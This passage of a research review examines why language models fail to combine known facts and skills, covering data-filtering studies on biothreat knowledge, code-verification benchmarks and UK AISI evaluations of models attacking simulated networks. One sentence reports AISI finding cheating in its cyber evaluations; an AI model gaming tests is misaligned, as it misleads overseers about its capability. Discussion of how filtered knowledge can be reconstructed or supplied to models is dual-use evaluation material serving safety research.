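| All four of these | 83% | 1% |

For unexposed people, no format helped. Some formats also damaged the model's recall of single facts about these people, which fell to 40% in one case. But even when the researchers counted only questions where the model got both parts right, its success rate on the full questions rounded to zero.

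The high scores for exposed people are weak evidence that the model can combine facts. If the pretraining text says that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, a question about where his friend was born needs only one lookup. Only the formats that included statements like this, which leave out the friend's name, helped. On three-hop questions, which the added text never answered directly, the model scored at most 15% even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

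Karmim et al. also describe exposure to combined facts as a necessary condition for hidden composition, which is too strong as a claim about all models. Llama 3 8B's training never included Nadia in a combined context, yet the model could sometimes get from her to Odersky. The two results are compatible if the bridge between the two facts is what needs the exposure. Scala, the bridge in Nadia's case, probably appears in many chains in pretraining text, whereas the bridges for Karmim et al.'s unexposed people were their friends, who were unexposed too. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. Karmim et al.'s models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 774 million parameters, and were trained only on text about the invented people.

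### Skills that work alone and fail together

Separately learned skills can also fail to combine. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes experiments with soft prompts, which are blocks of numbers that take the place of words in a model's prompt. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model itself, until the block makes the model perform one operation. One block might shift a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another might swap neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. To test the combination, the researchers put both blocks before the original digits and told the model which to apply first.

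Across four models that worked on digits and three that edited simple records, average accuracy on combined operations was never above 7.6%. Calling the model twice, with the output of the first operation as the input to the second, gave accuracy between 88.2% and 100%. The 88.2% figure includes a skill that had failed to train properly. This comparison shows that the skills can work in sequence, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the failure in one call, because two calls also use more computation.

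The researchers ran several controls to narrow down the cause. Leaving 20 empty positions between a block and the digits disabled 63 of 66 skills, so a skill could fail because of layout, whatever the second skill was. They then retrained the digit skills with random filler in the prompt to make the skills tolerate the distance. On the smallest model, every retrained skill scored 100% alone and still worked with filler in between, but median accuracy on pairs of skills was 0.3%.

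To test whether any block of that length and magnitude would do the same damage, the researchers replaced the second skill with random numbers matched on both. On the two smaller Qwen models, the first skill worked with the random block but not with the trained one in 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs. On the other two models, the random block often disabled the first skill too, so the control was much less conclusive.

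The skills did combine with operations that were present during their own training, with a median accuracy of 100%. This suggested that skills needed to be trained with the operations they would later be combined with, so the researchers trained skills alongside fixed partners, which were blocks of numbers that each performed an operation. On two Qwen models, median accuracy with those partners rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. When the researchers swapped each partner for another block that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had adapted to the particular blocks rather than to the operations they performed.

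Attempts to find the mechanism inside the models failed. Soft prompts are also an unusual way to teach skills, and written instructions combined much better in some cases. When the largest model received two record edits as text, and the edits affected different fields, its score with one call came within ten percentage points of its score with two calls on 16 of 18 pairs. For all 18 pairs, the soft prompts interfered with each other. So the low scores shouldn't be generalized to a model that reads instructions or learned both skills in ordinary training. They do show that a model can score perfectly on each skill alone and still fail almost completely on the pair.

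### Facts inferred from scattered documents

But models can sometimes reconstruct a fact that no document states, so removing a dangerous fact from training data may not be safe if related facts remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so no single distance revealed much about its location. When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, with none of the distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about local food, giving the right dish an average probability of 57% when the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries.

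Other tasks produced similar results. After training on only inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could write definitions of simple functions such as x + 14. Models trained on individual coin flips could often tell a coin that landed heads 80% of the time from one that landed heads 70% of the time, a distinction that requires evidence from more than a hundred flips. Putting examples in the prompt worked worse than training on them, although the researchers limited prompts to 200 examples and didn't allow written reasoning.

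The training behind these successes differed in an important way from the training behind the failures with invented couples. A model that has to predict thousands of distances from City 50337 does better if it treats the city as Paris, so training pushes it towards the hidden fact. Linking Russ to Showing doesn't help a model predict the training data for Russ and Hay, so it would have to make that link for the first time when someone asked the question. The food question resembles the one about Nadia's programming language. It joins something new to a real place the model already knows a lot about.

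Another result from the same study suggests that inferring a hidden component and combining two components are different abilities. GPT-3.5 learned the functions separately and could define many of them, but when it had to apply one function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even after practice at combining some of the other functions.

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to piece together clues from their training data in situations that mattered for safety, because those would require much more complex inferences. The training sets in their experiments contained little except clues, whereas in real pretraining data the clues are scattered among irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and both models are now far behind the best.

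Later experiments have found more inferences of this kind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several from 2025. In one, a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could say that the code it wrote was insecure. In another, researchers trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century, and it began to act as though it were living in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes evidence that models absorb more from sources that other training data has shown to be reliable. These cases involve broad patterns in the data, which are easier to pick up than a precise laboratory procedure would be.

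### Removing knowledge while its pieces remain

Developers increasingly filter dangerous material out of pretraining data, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The most direct test of whether this works is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The study then tested the models on questions about subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses.

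The filtered models scored at chance on questions that required them to judge each possible answer separately, but their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text meant to restore the missing knowledge, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The filtered models did not fill the gaps using whatever clues remained in the ordinary biology text.

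This is good evidence for filtering, but only for models of that size and tests of that kind. Even the unfiltered model was weak, scoring only about 50% on the original multiple-choice exam. The questions mostly tested recall, and the models couldn't reason in writing. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions they otherwise got wrong. An attacker could supply such material through a search tool. The researchers note that the model would then give the attacker less additional help, since a person could use the same tool without it, but this assumes that the person could understand and combine what they found.

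Studies of harmless facts show how hard it is to remove all the sources of a piece of knowledge. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers altered recent batches of training data so that the two names in a fact no longer appeared together. This reduced learning, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every mention of the names. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model could still state many facts in Persian after researchers had removed the Persian sentences that contained them. The model could draw on what it had learned in English, which the researchers had deliberately kept.

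A model may also be able to recall a fact that its training data never states. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models recalled facts whose two names never appeared together in a matching sentence, apparently by guessing likely answers and drawing on related facts. Similarly, models trained without any phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned to handle them from related grammatical constructions. But this kind of learning is not dependable. When other researchers taught models invented words, the models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

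A stricter filter catches more unwanted material but also removes more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens instead. Neither approach can remove general knowledge of chemistry or biology without making the model useless for those subjects.

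Two papers from late 2026 question how much protection comes from the missing information itself. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the remaining safe data can support a harmful task, and that the slow recovery of the *Deep Ignorance* models may partly reflect how their parameters are arranged. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show that developers can do better than filtering alone. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and interspersed ordinary pretraining on filtered data with training that made the model worse at medicine. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

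The experiment with invented couples illustrates the remaining problem on a small scale. The models had learned both facts in each chain, but no document combined them. They failed completely when they had to answer immediately and mostly succeeded when they could reason in writing first. A filtered model that fails a recall test could therefore still work out a missing fact in writing, and current models are much better at written reasoning than those that Balesni and colleagues tested. A test can also make a filtered model appear to have kept knowledge that it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on their original exam, where blind guessing would score 25%. A convincing test of a filter would block such shortcuts, let the model reason in writing, and give it the documents that an attacker could easily find.

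## Problems whose steps are solved singly but not together

Composition failures also occur when models are allowed to write out their reasoning. To attribute such a failure to combining the parts, evaluators have to show that the model could do each part. A single correct answer to each sub-question is weak evidence of that. The double-gate method of Yu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is a stricter check.

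### One question through both gates

Yu and colleagues used 79 facts to build 390 questions about the dates and order of historical events. A model must either put events in order or identify what happened after a given event or within a given period. Each question requires two to eleven facts.

In one question, the model must rank the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War from earliest to latest. To pass the first gate, it must date each event correctly in all four wordings, which takes 16 correct answers. To pass the second, it must correctly answer four sub-questions, one for each event, worded to match the full question.

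Suppose the model dates penicillin to 1928, the moon landing to 1969, the telephone to 1876 and the end of the First World War to 1918 every time. It has passed both gates, so its answer to the full question counts. The right order is telephone, end of the war, penicillin, moon landing. If the model puts penicillin before the end of the war, Yu and colleagues record a composition failure. If it had dated penicillin to 1915 under just one wording, they would have dropped the question, whatever the model's final answer.

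In these questions, no lookup depends on the result of another, unlike in the chain from Tesla to radon. The model can recall all the dates separately and then has to compare them. The standard prompt also lets it write one to four sentences of reasoning before it answers.

Although the stricter check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that the usual check would have accepted, it lowered each model's overall failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unreliable facts therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

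### How often the models failed

The small models Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepHermes 3 each reliably knew 88% to 90% of the facts. On two-fact questions that passed both gates, they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time, respectively. Yu and colleagues consider this their clearest sign that models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how well they combine it.

Those percentages come from small samples, with failures on 0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19 questions. A model that fails none of 17 questions could still have a true failure rate of almost 20%, so this result doesn't show that the first two models differ. On a larger set of 360 short questions, DeepHermes failed 16%, Qwen2.5 failed 11% and Qwen3 again failed none. Qwen3 does seem better at combining facts, but the 47-point difference is probably exaggerated.

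Failure rose with the number of facts. Qwen2.5 failed 12% of questions with two facts, 70% with four, 79% with six and 81% with eight. The jump from two to four is partly because the two-fact questions were an easy control that compared events more than 50 years apart. Failure also depended on the kind of question. With four facts, Qwen3 failed 5 of 13 questions about what came after a given event, but 13 of 14 that asked for a full ranking. Four events have 24 possible orders, and a ranking is wrong if even one event is misplaced.

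Some of the answers recorded as failures were correct. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers, and when a person checked 225 of its decisions, it had accepted only 57% of the answers that the person judged correct. The sample deliberately included many answers that were hard to mark, so the usual error rate is probably lower, but the true failure rates must still be lower than the published ones.

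The answer keys are also unreliable in places. One sample question asks which of four events fell between the end of the First World War and the moon landing. Only one event is supposed to qualify, but both the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis do. In a related pilot test, Qwen3 had to name an event between Sputnik 1 and the moon landing. It correctly named Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, but Yu and colleagues list this as a composition failure because their key gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as the answer.

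Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 failed 88.9% of the 36 questions whose parts it got right, but their figures contradict each other, so this rate is not usable evidence. They gave the model 165 questions about invented families, places and quantities. Every fact was in the prompt, so the failures, if real, would not be due to trouble recalling the facts. In one group of 33 questions, the model got 97% of the full questions right, which leaves one wrong answer, yet they count 11 failures in that group. The failures they list for the separate groups add up to 28, but they give a total of 32. The 88.9% rate also fits poorly with Greenblatt's finding that Opus 4.5 could follow two-hop and three-hop chains perfectly when the links were in the prompt.

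### More room to reason

Yu and colleagues say that written reasoning cut failures three- to fivefold, but their figures for Qwen3 show about a two- to fourfold reduction, from a baseline that already included a few sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3 could write up to 16,000 tokens, its failure rate fell from 57% to 29% on questions with four facts and from 92% to 23% on those with eight. Of 32 questions it had failed earlier, it now answered 23 correctly. Its failure rate fell to 4% on ranking questions but was still 53% on questions about what came after a given event.

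Without the few sentences of reasoning, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on 122 questions whose facts it could recall. The prompt allowed the model to answer that the evidence was insufficient, and the share of such answers rose from 3% to 25%. So some of the recorded composition failures are cases where the model declined to answer.

### Training on combined questions

Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 on combined questions. The model answered each practice question eight times, and the training reinforced the attempts that reached correct final answers. The table shows how often each version failed.

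| Facts per training question | Two facts | Four facts | Six facts | Eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| 2 or 4 | 4% | 25% | 60% | 74% |
| 2, 4 or 6 | 4% | 24% | 52% | 77% |
| 2, 4 or 6, with more training | 0% | 9% | 28% | 72% |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8, with more training | 0% | 8% | 21% | 36% |

After training, the failure rate on questions that combine four facts fell by 45 to 62 percentage points. The share of facts the model recalled reliably hardly changed, so the training must have affected how the model used them. But the improvement transferred poorly to longer questions. A model trained on questions with up to six facts still failed 72% of those with eight.

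The model may also have been trained on the test questions. The training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has for the same numbers of facts. If they are the same questions, some of the improvement could come from memorised answers, and the only fair test would be on questions with numbers of facts not used in training. The best result of that kind is a fall from 79% to 60% on six-fact questions, after training on two-fact and four-fact questions.

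Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the same questions to reproduce the correct answers directly, it still failed 64% of the four-fact questions. Training it to copy worked solutions gave a failure rate of 77%, slightly worse than with no training. A model that had simply stored the answers should have done better.

Yu and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the failure rates they found are a poor guide to the best current systems.

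### Common sense plus arithmetic

In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models on 260 questions they wrote by hand. Each question requires a choice based on common sense, followed by one arithmetic operation.

In one question, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All the electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet, and the model must count them. The answer is five: the drill, the three cords and the leaf blower. Alazraki and colleagues tested the common-sense step alone by removing the quantities and asking which items go into the cabinet. They tested the arithmetic alone by naming the electrical items and asking how many there were.

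Sixty-one models with publicly available weights answered 180 of the questions and were allowed to reason in writing. The median model got more than 85% right on each step. The models could typically do both steps separately for almost 75% of the questions, but the median score on the combined questions was 42%.

The 16 models that the researchers examined more closely solved both steps separately in 80% of cases on average, and the combined problem in 51%. The researchers call this 29-point difference the compositionality gap. By Press and colleagues' measure, the gap would be at least 29 out of 80, or 36%.

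Alazraki and colleagues found no such gap in people. They recruited 45 non-experts, who worked without calculators and got both steps right for 79% of the questions and the combined question right 83% of the time. The combined score can be higher because different people answered the combined question and its parts. Many of the models did better than these people on the separate steps but worse on the combined questions.

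The same 16 models had almost no gap on two older sets of problems, one with two facts per question and one with two arithmetic steps, so having two steps can't by itself explain the gap on the new questions. A prompting method that makes the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions reduced that gap only from 29 to 27 points.

When the researchers put the quantities back into the common-sense question, accuracy fell, but much less than on the combined question, so extra length was not the main problem either. A model can thus pick out the electrical items from the full list, quantities included, when asked which they are, but often fails to do so when asked how many there are. This suggests that the models often fail to detect that they have to select items before counting them.

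### Is rare training data to blame?

Alazraki and colleagues argue that questions of this mixed kind are rare in training data, so models treat them as ordinary arithmetic. Their first piece of evidence is that the models predicted the words of the combined questions slightly less well than those of the separate steps, as expected if the models had seen fewer questions like the combined ones.

The second piece of evidence comes from the neurons, or individual computing units, that contributed most to the correct answer in two of the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for the combined question overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step but only 3% with those for the common-sense step. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the combined question and the arithmetic question have nearly the same wording and exactly the same answer, while the answer to the common-sense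 question is a list of objects. The combined and arithmetic questions would probably share more neurons even in a model that combined the steps perfectly.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. A more direct test would train a model on many mixed questions and see whether the gap closes on new ones.

The gap was smaller in some larger models. Llama 3.1 8B could do both steps for 68% of the questions and solved 33% of the combined ones, while the figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 90% and 73%. In a smaller trial with closed models, OpenAI's o3-mini got 88% on each step and 72% on the combination, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 92% and 94% on the steps and 71% on the combination. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the published results can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still have the gap.

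### Examples of the parts can hurt

Another experiment shows more directly what happens when a model doesn't recognise a combined task. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) taught models small tasks through examples in the prompt. An asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words meant swapping them, so "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad". When both symbols appeared, the model had to perform both operations, so the answer to "* Rich Humble #" was "Proud Poor".

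The researchers tested 12 open models on nine combined tasks like this one. More examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but more examples of the two simple tasks usually lowered it, even though they demonstrated the skills the combined task required. For one Llama model with 13 billion parameters, average accuracy dropped by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

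In their wrong answers, the models often did only one of the two operations, such as giving the opposites without swapping them. This happened more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. The models appear to have imitated examples with similar symbols, whether or not those examples covered the whole task. When Liu and colleagues changed the symbols in the combined examples and the question so that they no longer resembled those of the simple tasks, the number of simple examples had little effect.

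Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help, because the models could still match the simple examples to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting each simple example as a combined task with a step missing, and marking the gap with a special symbol to show where each skill belonged.

An evaluator trying to get a model's best performance might add demonstrations of every component, but on these tasks that would have made the models look less capable than they were. The newest models in the study were Llama 3.3 70B and two models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model, so the effect may be weaker or absent in current frontier models.

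### Program functions that do not fit together

In programming, software can check whether the parts fit together. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer can give each function a specification that states what it requires of its input and what it guarantees about its output. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every allowed input. When one function passes its result to another, the first function's guarantee has to satisfy the second's requirement.

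In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Dafny to build a benchmark called DafnyCOMP. They joined two to five functions into a chain, removed the specifications, and asked models to write new ones that would let the verifier approve the whole program.

One of their examples involves a function, digitSum, which adds up the digits of a number. The code is correct, but its specification is missing a line guaranteeing that the result is never negative. This does no harm when the function stands alone, but in the joined program the next function requires a non-negative input. The verifier can't prove that digitSum will supply one, so it rejects the program even though each function works.

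Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 300 such programs. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced an approved program for 7% of them within eight attempts, and most models succeeded on fewer than 2%. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark to 400 programs in the version published the next year, where the best model scored 2% on the chains.

The researchers contrast these scores with success rates above 58% on single functions. But the single-function scores come from other benchmarks, which use different functions. In one of them, DafnyBench, the specification is provided and the model only has to restore hints that help the verifier complete its proof. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the models could have specified each DafnyCOMP function on its own. DafnyCOMP was very hard for these models, but its results don't show how much of the difficulty came from combining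 the functions.

Xu and colleagues also suggest that the architecture of current models is the cause, partly because extra attempts hardly helped. But feedback can help more than repeated guessing. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) let Gemini 3.1 Pro see the verifier's error messages and revise its work up to 20 times. Its success rate on DafnyBench rose from 68.5% with a single attempt to 92.7%. This experiment did not test joined functions, and there appears to be no published DafnyCOMP result for any model from late 2026.

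### Joined code in October 2026

A different benchmark provides more recent evidence. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, combined existing programming problems into larger ones and tested two strong models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. They used four kinds of task:

- repairing several bugs in the same program
- completing the specifications and proofs for a chain of functions
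- working out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input
- deciding whether two programs always produce the same output.

| Task | Model | One part | Two parts | Three parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 87% | 79% | not tested |
| Bug repair | Kimi K3 | 82% | 62% | 44% | not tested |
| Proofs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 69% | 35% | 0% |
| Proofs | Kimi K3 | 88% | 70% | 58% | 0% |
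| Running time | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 65% | 58% | 35% |
| Running time | Kimi K3 | 64% | 60% | 49% | 39% |
| Same output | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 90% | 89% | 72% |
| Same output | Kimi K3 | 95% | 88% | 91% | 73% |

The proof task resembles DafnyCOMP but uses Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 94% chance of completing each function's proof and the chances were independent, it would complete 83% of three-function chains and 54% of ten-function chains. It actually completed 35% of the three-function chains and none of the ten-function chains. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the connections between functions, since each specification has to support the next call as well as describe its own function.

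Scores on single functions also did not predict which model would do better on chains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on single functions, but Kimi K3 completed 58% of the three-function chains, compared with 35% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models had up to ten rounds of feedback from the verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol used every round on the two-function and three-function chains it could not verify, so a larger budget might raise its score. For chains of ten functions, Verus accepted 19 of the model's 100 programs, but all 19 left out required specifications and so proved only a simplified version of the problem. Had Fang and colleagues relied on the verifier alone, they would have reported a success rate of 19% instead of zero.

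Bug repair gives the clearest evidence of composition failure in a strong model. In one task, a function in a program that prints tables has two bugs. One shifts the column headers when a user hides the row labels, and the other creates headers for an empty table. The model gets only a list of the failing tests, without a description of either bug or the number of bugs.

GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 200 single bugs, so bad luck with one bug is unlikely to explain its failures on groups of three. Even if its true success rate on single bugs were only 98%, it should have repaired about 94% of the groups, but it repaired 79%. In every failure where Fang and colleagues had tested each bug separately, it had repaired all of them alone. The same was true of 39% of Kimi K3's failures and 8% of those of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. Qwen3.5-9B mostly failed because it couldn't repair the individual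 bugs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble finding them all from a single list of failing tests or made a repair that interfered with another.

When comparing programs, the models increasingly answered "different" for matching programs as the programs got longer. A model can show that two programs differ by finding one difference, but to show that they match, it has to check every part. With ten parts, both models still recognised almost all the programs that differed, but their accuracy on programs that always gave the same output had fallen from above 97% with one part to 46% for one model and 51% for the other.

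Fang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts and tested it on new problems. Training on single bugs alone raised its success rate on pairs from 18% to 43%, and adding combined problems raised it to 52%. Training on the components helps a lot when a model's main problem is that it handles them unreliably. But even training on single bugs, pairs and groups of three raised success on groups of three only from 7% to 13%.

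GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Fang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so it is still unknown how much better the newest models are at joining functions.

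## Hacking exercises and complete network attacks

Breaking into an organisation's network takes far more steps than repairing three bugs in a program, and many steps depend on earlier ones. Evaluators test AI models on the individual skills involved and on complete attacks against simulated networks. In early 2026 no model had completed the UK government's simulated attack on a small company. By December two models could break into a much better protected network in every run not cut short by a technical fault.

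### Single exercises and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, evaluators hide a piece of data, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness. The model must find the weakness and use it to retrieve the flag. Each exercise tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Marking is simple because evaluators only have to check whether the model retrieved the flag.

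A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers. Evaluators put a model on the network with a goal, and the model has to find and carry out every step of the attack by itself. This makes a range an end-to-end test, unlike a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, which is a component test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs both hacking exercises and simulated attacks on complete networks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Both ranges give the model access to the network from the start,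 so they leave out the part of a real attack where the attacker gets in from outside.

### The results of spring 2026

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level CTFs. Before April 2025, no model could solve any CTFs at that level. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

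Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came largely from the three runs in which it completed the attack. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps behind its average of 22. The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, not far above the average for Opus 4.6.

AISI then received a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and 6 out of 10 with about 31% to 83%, so the difference between the two checkpoints on this range could be chance.

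The same models did much better on single exercises, even long ones. AISI's set of CTFs includes six that it estimates would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process. Yet GPT-5.5 failed the 20-hour range in seven of ten attempts.

The six exercises are not steps of the range, so this only resembles a composition failure. A model could solve all six and still fail the range because of one step it can't do. Some of the solved exercises may also overstate the models' skill, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

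### How an early block hides later skills

The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range about industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the test provided no evidence about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

Any test with steps in a fixed order has this problem. If the score is the number of steps completed, a model that can't get past the third of seven steps gets the same score whether it would have found the last four easy or impossible.

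The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version may already have had the industrial skills and failed only because of the IT steps, or the model may have gained both sets of skills between versions. An evaluator could find out by starting the earlier version just past the point where it got stuck, much as Wang and colleagues gave models the answers to intermediate steps of mathematics problems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a related approach in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. It designs its scenarios to measure each capability separately within a realistic operation.

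The April result was out of date within weeks, because a model that had failed the whole industrial range then completed it without a new model release.

### Stopping a model too soon

Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, and a tight limit can make a capable model fail. When AISI measures trends over time, it allows 2.5 million tokens per exercise so that it can compare old and new models. It allows up to 100 million on the ranges.

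A token limit like this can make a model appear to have a composition failure even when it has no trouble combining steps. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones took a million tokens, a model with a limit of 2.5 million would pass every step when tested on each separately, but would run out of tokens during the third step of the full attack. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

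The same analysis found that the number of tokens an AI agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a task takes a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which usually have the most steps to combine.

A larger token budget greatly increased measured ability. At an 80% success rate, the best models of mid-2026 had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because in May the longest exercise in the set took only 12 hours. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

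*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. Going from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens takes just over five doublings, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Its 3 completions out of 10 are therefore a lower bound on what it could do with a larger budget.

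Individual attempts were cheap even with larger budgets. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, a success costs $50. The cost per success is high when the limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again when the limit is very high, because the evaluator pays for runs that have already gone wrong. An evaluator with little money could reasonably choose the limit that gives the lowest cost per success, although a well-funded attacker might use a higher one.

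Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking, where a step visibly works or fails. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The software around the model, called a scaffold, also matters. For the long runs, AISI used a tool that lets a model keep track of more of its earlier work, but could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the tool. Older models gained less than newer ones with the same type of scaffold, so some of the gain came from the models themselves.

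### People with chatbots, then agents without people

A model that can't complete an attack alone might still help a person do so. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test this. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete operation broken into a series of questions.

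The trial generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing whole chains, but this doesn't rule out that the chatbots helped. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI. With groups this small, such differences could be due to chance.

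Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, so completion rates there could not show whether AI helped with individual steps. Scores on individual questions were more informative, and showed that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a chatbot refuse a request, and 40% of the participants who were refused needed at least three follow-ups.

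RAND then gave the same challenges to an AI agent, Claude Code, which is Anthropic's software for letting its models run commands and write programs (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The participants in the first study had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze.

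At least three things changed between the studies:

- The models were newer.
- The models worked inside a scaffold that could act on the target directly, whereas the chatbots could only advise.
- No participant had to understand the advice, choose the next step and carry it out.

RAND's results can't show how much each contributed because all three changed together. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would help separate the effect of the newer models from that of the scaffold. Giving the 2026 models to a new group of participants as ordinary chatbots would show how much of the difficulty came from the people. AISI's comparisons of old and new models under similar conditions suggest that the newer models account for some of the improvement, but not how much.

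A person using a model is supposed to join the steps, but here the people may have limited the results. If so, a trial of people using chatbots can understate the danger from the same models when they run as agents.

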